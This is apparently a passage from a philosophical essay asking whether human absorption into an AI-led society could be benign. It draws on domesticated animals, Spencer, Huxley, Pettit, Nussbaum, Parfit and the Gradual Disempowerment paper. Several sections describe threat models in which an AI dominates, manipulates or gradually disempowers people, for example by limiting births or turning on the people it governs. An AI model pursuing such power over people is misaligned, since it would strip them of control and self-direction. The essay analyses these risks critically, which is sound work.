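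One could reply that farming benefits broilers by bringing them into existence, since few of them would have hatched without it. Whether existence can be a benefit is a difficult question in ethics, and even people who answer yes usually mean only a life with more good in it than bad. The reply therefore depends on how well broilers live, and the evidence on that weakens it. *The ‘sustainability gap’ of US broiler chicken production* lists skin inflammation, lameness, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen and stress from crowding among the welfare problems of conventional farms.

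Harari's criticism applies much less to some other domesticated animals. A pet cat with a comfortable home may live longer and suffer less than a wildcat. Zeder's mutualism can describe both the cat and the broiler, so we can't use it to determine whether either is well off.

### Can they go back?

A *feral* population descends from domesticated animals but lives without human care. Feral populations show that a domesticated lineage can keep the ability to leave the larger system, which mitochondria have lost.

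Dogs, cats and pigs can all survive without people. Spengler and colleagues report that the political scientist James Scott does not consider them fully domesticated for that reason. Horses and cattle have also established feral herds, but cattle can no longer rejoin a wild population of their own kind because their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct.

Going feral doesn't necessarily restore what domestication took away. The blog post *Cattle aurochs and brain volume* (2021) predicts that feral cattle would very likely evolve larger brains, because dingoes, which descend from domestic dogs, have larger brains for their size than other dogs do. But the study of pig skulls found that the brains of feral pigs in Australia had shrunk further instead of returning to the size of wild boars' brains. The researchers think this was probably an adaptation to drought and scarce food.

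Siegel (2023), in *Broiler genetics and the future outlook*, notes that red junglefowl still cross fully with domestic chickens, so a domestic lineage could recover some wild traits by interbreeding. But this wouldn't help a broiler that escapes from a farm. Bennett and colleagues say that broilers can't live without intensive human care, and most would be unlikely to reach maturity even if nobody slaughtered them. The domestic silkmoth is even less likely to return to the wild by itself, because it can't fly from predators or to new food plants.

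The success of a feral population is also weak evidence of how most animals would fare outside. Suppose that 100 pigs escape, 90 die in the first winter, and the other ten found a population that lasts for centuries. The lineage has kept its ability to leave, but most of the pigs that escaped could have been better off on the farm, at least until the farmer slaughtered them.

The ability to live without people protects an animal from bad treatment only if it can leave. A farm pig might manage well in a nearby wood, but the farmer can treat it as badly as he likes as long as the gate is shut. A cat that can leave by an open window and find food elsewhere is much better protected. If it still comes home every evening, that is better evidence that living with people suits it than the size of the cat population, however large.

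## By what standard would absorption into an AI-led system be benign?

People in a society run by AI might be free to come and go, like a cat with an open window, or confined, like a hen in a closed shed. Both societies could look orderly and productive from outside. Whether either is benign depends on whose good matters, the members' or the system's.

### Whose good counts

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer compared societies with living bodies in his 1860 essay *The Social Organism*. Both grow and become more complex, their parts come to depend on each other, and the whole outlives the parts. But in most animals only the nervous system feels, whereas in a society every member does. Spencer thought an animal's parts should serve the animal because it can be happy or miserable, which a society can't be because it "has no corporate consciousness". He concluded that the state exists solely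 for its citizens, and that nobody may sacrifice the citizens' welfare to some supposed benefit of the state.

On this view, if a country's output doubles while every citizen becomes more miserable, nothing has gone better, because only the citizens can be better or worse off.

Spencer's conclusion depends on a fact about societies that would change if the AI running one could feel, because its welfare would then count too. People's welfare would count for no less, but anyone who simply added up happiness might be willing to sacrifice them. Suppose an arrangement gives the AI 1,000 units of happiness and takes one unit from each of 500 people. Total happiness rises by 500 units. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a being whose gains outweigh other people's losses in this way a *utility monster*. Protecting people from one requires adding to Spencer's rule that a greater capacity for happiness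 gives nobody the right to use others.

Spencer's own essay illustrates the danger. He claimed, without offering evidence, that people in laborious occupations feel less than people of high culture. Those in charge have often found it convenient to believe this about their workers, and the owners of a powerful AI might too.

Spencer wanted a small state, but the biologist T. H. Huxley argued in *Administrative Nihilism* (1871), a defence of state education, that comparing society to a body supports the opposite. A body would soon fail if its brain could interfere with a muscle only to stop it from hindering another. A real brain rules the parts "with a rod of iron". If the analogy proved anything, Huxley said, it would justify far more government than Britain had, and more than he himself wanted.

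Huxley therefore argued instead that people affect each other more as civilisation advances, so that a neighbour whose drains spread typhoid restricts your freedom as surely as one who threatens you with a pistol. He also thought government existed for the good of mankind, by which he meant all the happiness each person can enjoy without reducing anyone else's. So he and Spencer agreed about whose good counted but not about how much control it required. An AI-led system could likewise exist entirely for people's benefit and still control them closely.

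Huxley thought a society was more like a molecule than a body. A molecule's atoms give up some freedom when they join but keep their own powers, and the molecule breaks up when they leave. His reason was that no higher organism develops from beings that were originally independent. An animal does grow from a single cell, but its mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived alone. Independent beings can therefore form a union that their descendants cannot leave, which makes Huxley's contrast between societies and bodies much less reassuring.

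Heylighen's remark that a solitary cockroach is no freer than a termite offers another kind of reassurance. On the Principia Cybernetica Web, he asked readers which they would rather be and suggested that neither life is attractive.

The remark shows that living alone is not enough to make a creature free. But it concerns only self-direction, since a cockroach can reproduce independently and many worker termites never reproduce. It also depends on insects having so little freedom to lose. Connecting a thermostat to a central computer takes no freedom from the thermostat, but a woman who has chosen her work, friends and religion loses a great deal if a system starts to choose them for her. For people, we need to compare life inside the system with the life they could direct outside it, and the insect example doesn't help us do that.

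### Four standards

The simplest standard is *numbers and survival*, under which absorption is benign if humanity survives and multiplies. It is easy to apply, and survival matters because extinct people have no welfare. But the standard ignores quality of life, so broiler chickens meet it better than any wild bird despite their poor welfare.

One could improve this standard by counting only lives worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that adding up the welfare in those lives creates a problem, because a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living has a higher total than a smaller, flourishing one. Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a trillion units in total, while ten trillion people with one unit each have ten trillion. If humanity were the first population, an AI that replaced it with the second would, by this measure, have made the world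 ten times better.

A second standard is *felt welfare*, how good or bad life feels to the individual living it. It explains why a broiler's lameness is worse than a mitochondrion's loss of genes. But an AI might make people feel content without giving them anything else they want. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, and he expected most of us to refuse to plug in. If he was right, we want to do things and know people, not just feel as if we do.

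The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they were already in Nozick's experience machine, and many chose to stay. So part of our reluctance to enter it may be attachment to whatever life we have. This weakens Nozick's objection, but it also suggests that people born into an AI-led system might prefer it only because they were used to it.

A third standard is *self-direction and freedom from domination*. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit held that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. A slave whose master is kind may do what he likes all day, but he depends on the master's goodwill and must be careful not to lose it. An AI that let people choose nearly everything could give them a great deal of self-direction, but it would still dominate them if it could withdraw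 that permission whenever it chose.

Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who is almost certain never to interfere takes away very little of it. Over long periods the two views have similar consequences. If there is a 1% chance each year that an AI turns on the people it governs, the chance that it does so within a century is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People would need to be extremely sure of its goodwill before they could ignore its power.

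Pettit's standard may be too demanding for a world with a superintelligence, since a machine far more capable than any human could perhaps interfere with anyone regardless of the rules. If so, joining on good terms would not free people from domination. They would need a way to stop the machine, or would have to avoid building it.

The fourth standard is *endorsement*, or whether the absorbed people approve. It lets people judge their own lives, but they may approve only because they have no better choice. Huxley argued in his essay that even a slaveholder relies on a kind of contract, in which the slave works in return for food and for not being flogged. The slave accepts, Huxley wrote, "seeing no better terms to be had". Huxley meant this to show that no society rests on force alone, but it is much better evidence that acceptance means little when refusal brings a beating.

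### Learning to like it

Approval can be misleading even when nobody makes threats. People can form *adaptive preferences* by adjusting their wants to the options they have left. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrates this in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer feels frustrated, and anyone who asked only whether he had what he wanted would find nothing wrong.

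Elster did not think every change of taste was suspect, since people can deliberately train themselves to want less and can learn from experience. Someone who moves to the country for work and comes to love it may have discovered something about herself. One test is whether the new preference lasts when the lost option returns. Her preference is probably genuine if she turns down a good job in the city, whereas a fox that jumps for the grapes as soon as the branch bends down disliked them because he couldn't reach them.

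In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, an Indian woman who had spent much of her life carrying bricks at a kiln. The women there did heavier work than the men for less pay and had no chance of promotion, yet Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people are treated. She proposed judging a society by what its members are actually able to do and be, including whether they can live in good health, be safe from violence, plan their own lives and take part in politics.

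The obvious objection is that somebody has to write the list. It would be arrogant to tell a contented nun that she only thinks she wants to live in a convent. Worse, a ruling AI could use such a list to dismiss any complaint on the grounds that the people complaining did not know what was good for them.

It seems better to keep asking people what they want, but to give their answers more weight when they know what the alternatives are like, can choose them, and risk nothing by complaining. A former banker who has entered a convent and could leave tomorrow easily meets these conditions. Someone who grew up with an AI that taught her, employed her and chose her news would find them much harder to meet, because the system would have influenced both her options and what she wanted.

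### Born into the system

Suppose that each generation hands over to AI a tenth of the decisions its parents still made. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, people make only 12% of the decisions that the first generation made (0.9²⁰). No generation sees a dramatic loss, because each compares itself with its parents. The first generation might have refused if it had seen the result.

It is hard to say whom this change has harmed. The first generation gave up only a tenth of their decisions and probably got something in return. The last generation did not lose the freedom their ancestors gave up, because they never had it. A change on this scale also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so if their ancestors had refused, different people would have been born. A woman in the last generation cannot say that refusal would have made her better off, because she would not have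 existed. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*.

Parfit suggested comparing the possible populations instead. If the same number of people would live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived in their place. We can then call the change bad without finding anyone who lost by it.

There may also be victims, however, since not every complaint is about loss. A woman born into slavery may owe her existence to it, if her parents met on a plantation, but she can still justly demand that her master free her, because that demand doesn't require a different past. Someone born into an AI-led system could likewise object to suffering or domination that the system could end today. The non-identity problem therefore weakens the charge that absorption took something from later generations, but not the charge that the system mistreats them.

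Slow change can also turn out well for people born later. The spread of farming may have made life worse for many early farmers, but without it there would be no hospitals. Slow change also gives people time to stop, if they notice what is happening and can still reverse it. A generation can leave the next one a real choice by preserving the skills, land and legal powers needed to live without AI. If these disappear, its grandchildren may be unable to choose anything else, and may not know that people once had a choice.

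### Four possible outcomes

The four standards disagree most clearly when we apply them to particular futures.

In the first, people are *needed components*. The AI runs society and assigns people the work they can still do with fewer resources than it can. Humans have a similar role in Rainey and Hochberg's proposal, where they supply energy, bodies and reproduction.

In another, people are *kept dependants*. Machines do all the work, and the AI looks after people as we look after pets. Comments under the online post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compare ordinary humans to housecats among much more powerful creatures. One adds that even this may be hard to achieve, and that we could go extinct like the dodo instead. The comments also imagine technology raising some humans to higher levels, under a rule that the higher a being rises, the more closely its aims must match the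 interests of those below.

People might also become *merged minds*, joined so closely to the AI and each other that they share memories and decide as one. Or they might remain *members with exit and a veto*, who use the AI to coordinate society but can leave with enough resources to live, and can block changes that affect them.

| Outcome | Numbers and survival | Felt welfare | Self-direction and freedom from domination | Endorsement |
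|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed components | Safe while people are cheaper than machines | Good only as far as this improves their work or they can bargain for it | Poor, because the AI assigns the work | Weak evidence if they cannot refuse |
| Kept dependants | Depends on the AI's goodwill, and it may limit births | Could be excellent | Much everyday choice, but complete domination | Probably high, but hard to trust |
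| Merged minds | Unclear whether the original people survive | Could be excellent, though perhaps for only one mind | Perhaps high for the merged mind, but none for separate people | Only consent given before the merger is independent evidence |
| Members with exit and a veto | Good, unless slow decisions leave them exposed to danger | Varies, since people can choose badly | The best of the four, if both rights are real | Strong evidence, because people could say no |

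Whether kept dependants are well off depends on the standard used. A million people living in perfect comfort would do very well by felt welfare, but badly by population size and by Pettit's standard of freedom as non-domination. Owners usually decide whether a pet cat may have kittens, and are seldom cruel about it, and an AI could limit human births in the same way.

Merging raises a stranger problem. Suppose a thousand people merge into one mind that remembers all their lives and is delighted with its own life, so nobody is left to disagree. We could describe this as a thousand people gaining a richer life or as a thousand deaths and one birth, and asking the merged mind would not tell us which description is right.

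Spencer assumed that the members of a society "do not and cannot lose individual consciousness". If people did lose it by merging, his own argument would allow the whole to use its parts as freely as an animal uses its cells, since only the whole could then be happy or miserable. Whether absorption would be benign therefore depends almost entirely on whether people knew what they were agreeing to before they merged, and whether they could withdraw partway through.

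The last outcome looks best, but its protections are difficult to provide. If each of 1,000 members can veto any proposal, and each has a 99% chance of accepting a typical one, that proposal has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). An individual veto is therefore workable only for matters such as what happens to a person's own body or mind. Other decisions need something like a majority vote, which leaves minorities unprotected.

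Exit has limits too. The valley that feeds 1,000 farmers can feed only 100 foragers, so only the first hundred people can leave. To give everyone a real option to leave, a society would have to keep enough land, tools and knowledge outside the system, which would be expensive and would look wasteful while nobody used them.

### Does being needed protect people?

A system that would work less well without people has a reason to keep them alive, though a weaker one than it sounds. This gives the needed components in the table one apparent advantage over the kept dependants, who have to rely on someone's kindness.

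Imagine a system that cares only about output. A worker produces 100 units of goods a day and needs 20 to survive. If the cheapest machine that could do the same job costs 300 units a day to run, the system gains by keeping the worker alive as long as this costs less than 100. If the machine's cost falls to 50, the system will spend no more than 50 on the worker. If it falls to 10, the system does better to buy the machine and let the worker starve. In general, if *w* is what the worker produces, *m* the daily cost of a machine that can replace them and *s* the cost of survival, the worker can live by working only while

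min(*w*, *m*) ≥ *s*.

The left side is also only the most the system would pay. A worker who can neither leave nor refuse may get 20 units, however much a machine would cost. The system will add to this if better treatment raises output by more than it costs. For example, spending 10 more units on food and rest might raise the worker's output by 15. If another 10 would raise it by only 5, the system won't spend them, however unhappy the worker still is.

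The biological cases fit this pattern. Farmers need broilers, but that has not prevented lameness in the birds. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* needed their mitochondria until they acquired another way to perform the same function.

A system can also need people in general without needing anyone in particular. If 1,000 people share a job that 900 could do, the system loses nothing when one of them refuses to work. If 500 refuse together, the rest can't do the job, so the system has to respond to their demands. Being needed gives people power only when they can withhold their work, which usually requires the ability to organise.

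### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because people could vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems needed human labour and thought. If AI takes over that labour and thought, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and humanity could lose control even if no machine seizes it.

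Schools illustrate the argument. Suppose a government spends 200 million a year on them, and better-educated workers pay an extra 300 million in tax. Even a ruler who cared nothing for children would keep the schools open. If machines later do most of the work and the schools bring in only 50 million, the same ruler would close them. Voters who want schools can object, but the paper predicts that changes in one part of society will weaken people's defences in another. AI-generated material could change what voters want, and automated police would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

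Countries that live on oil give some idea of what might follow, because their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies provide generous services and allow little political opposition, so their citizens are somewhat like kept dependants. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they have power may therefore outlast one reason for having them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and engineers, so its example doesn't fully show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens at all.

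*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary on the paper, accepts an important part of its case. In the past, only cultures that kept people productive, and therefore alive, could last. If a religion had told everyone to stop farming, its followers would soon have starved. If machines did the farming, customs that were ruinous for people could persist.

But the commentary holds that these paths to disempowerment still rely on AI being misaligned, which roughly means pursuing aims other than those people intended. The commentary considers these paths much less worrying than an AI that deliberately seeks power.

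Whether this is right depends on what it means for an AI to be aligned. Suppose that three competing firms each have an AI that does exactly what the managers ask. Each firm replaces its staff with AI to avoid losing customers to the others, and soon most people are out of work, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone. The obedient AIs make the firms' owners more powerful, so it would be more accurate to say that a few people had gained power over the rest than that humanity had lost it. Everyone else would still be subordinated, but they could more easily identify whom to tax or vote against.

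One proposed remedy is to give everyone shares in the automated firms, so that people could live on the income even if nobody needed their work. This could make people very comfortable, but shares have value only while courts and governments enforce the rights that come with them. Huxley pointed out in 1871 that the state defines what property is, and that it would be justified in abolishing property if this clearly did more good. A state that no longer needed its citizens could abolish their shares without that justification.

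### Resistance

Another objection is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the paper for including only feedback that worsens disempowerment and leaving out feedback that would slow it. He notes that the paper compares disempowered people to "cattle in an industrial farm" and says little about revolt. He thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters in the United States have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

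These examples are only partly encouraging. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had more power because studios still needed scripts, and *Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to lose that kind of power. To work, resistance will probably have to come before machines can replace the people resisting. Jedlička gives a reason to hope that it might, since many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than weavers were. He also expects opposition from "AI-loyalists", who would defend the system because their jobs depend on it.

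He also objects to the paper's picture of one worldwide process. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and in different ways. These differences could protect people, because someone who disliked life in a highly automated country might move to another, and everyone could see how the alternatives were working out. This protection would be weaker if the automated countries became so much richer and stronger that the others had to copy them.

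Jedlička's most original suggestion is that the greatest upheaval may come from people's expectations. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over may strike, riot or elect radical governments long before it could. This effect, which he calls a *social singularity*, is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth, but not much reason to expect people to win, since a frightened government might respond by giving its police more AI.

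To tell who is right, we would need to know how many decisions people are giving up. How often people overrule an AI's advice, and whether they could still manage without it, would be better evidence of this than how much work AI does. Anthropic's figure for how much of its code Claude writes, for example, does not show who decided what to build.

### Can a whole be kind to its parts?

Kulveit has also worked on a more general theory of how wholes treat their parts. *Hierarchical Agency*, his edited conversation with Claude, describes agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of departments or a state made up of citizens. He calls the whole a *superagent* and the parts *subagents*. To decide whether something is an agent, he borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.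 A company usually passes this test, while a crowd in a shopping centre usually doesn't.

Kulveit thinks we lack the mathematics to describe such arrangements. He wants a theory that represents wholes and parts as the same kind of object, allows them to have different beliefs and goals, and can describe conflicts between them. It should also cover cases in which a superagent gains agency by reducing that of its subagents. This description comes close to a definition of subordination. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common way to analyse them.

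He hopes such a theory could eventually express what it means for a superagent to be *kind* to its subagents. His example is a single mind with conflicting desires. Some people suppress most of their desires, which he calls an "internal dictatorship", while he tries to find arrangements that all of his desires can accept. He does not yet have the theory, and he says he has no satisfactory account of what makes a group a real superagent.

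Adaptive preferences would severely test any definition of kindness. One of Kulveit's examples is a company that wants its employees to become more loyal. Suppose ten employees want their evenings free and the company makes them all work late. Judged by the number of wishes it satisfies, the company scores zero out of ten. If it then persuades them that they have always wanted to work late, it scores ten out of ten, although they still never see their families in the evening. A good definition would have to consider how the employees came to change their minds. Kulveit seems to see this, since he also wants to describe when a change in values is fair.

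Even a successful theory would leave Spencer's question open. A company may count as an agent by Dennett's test because it is useful to treat it as one, but it can't enjoy its profits or suffer from its losses. Treating companies and people as the same kind of object may simplify the mathematics, but that doesn't mean they have the same claim to kindness.
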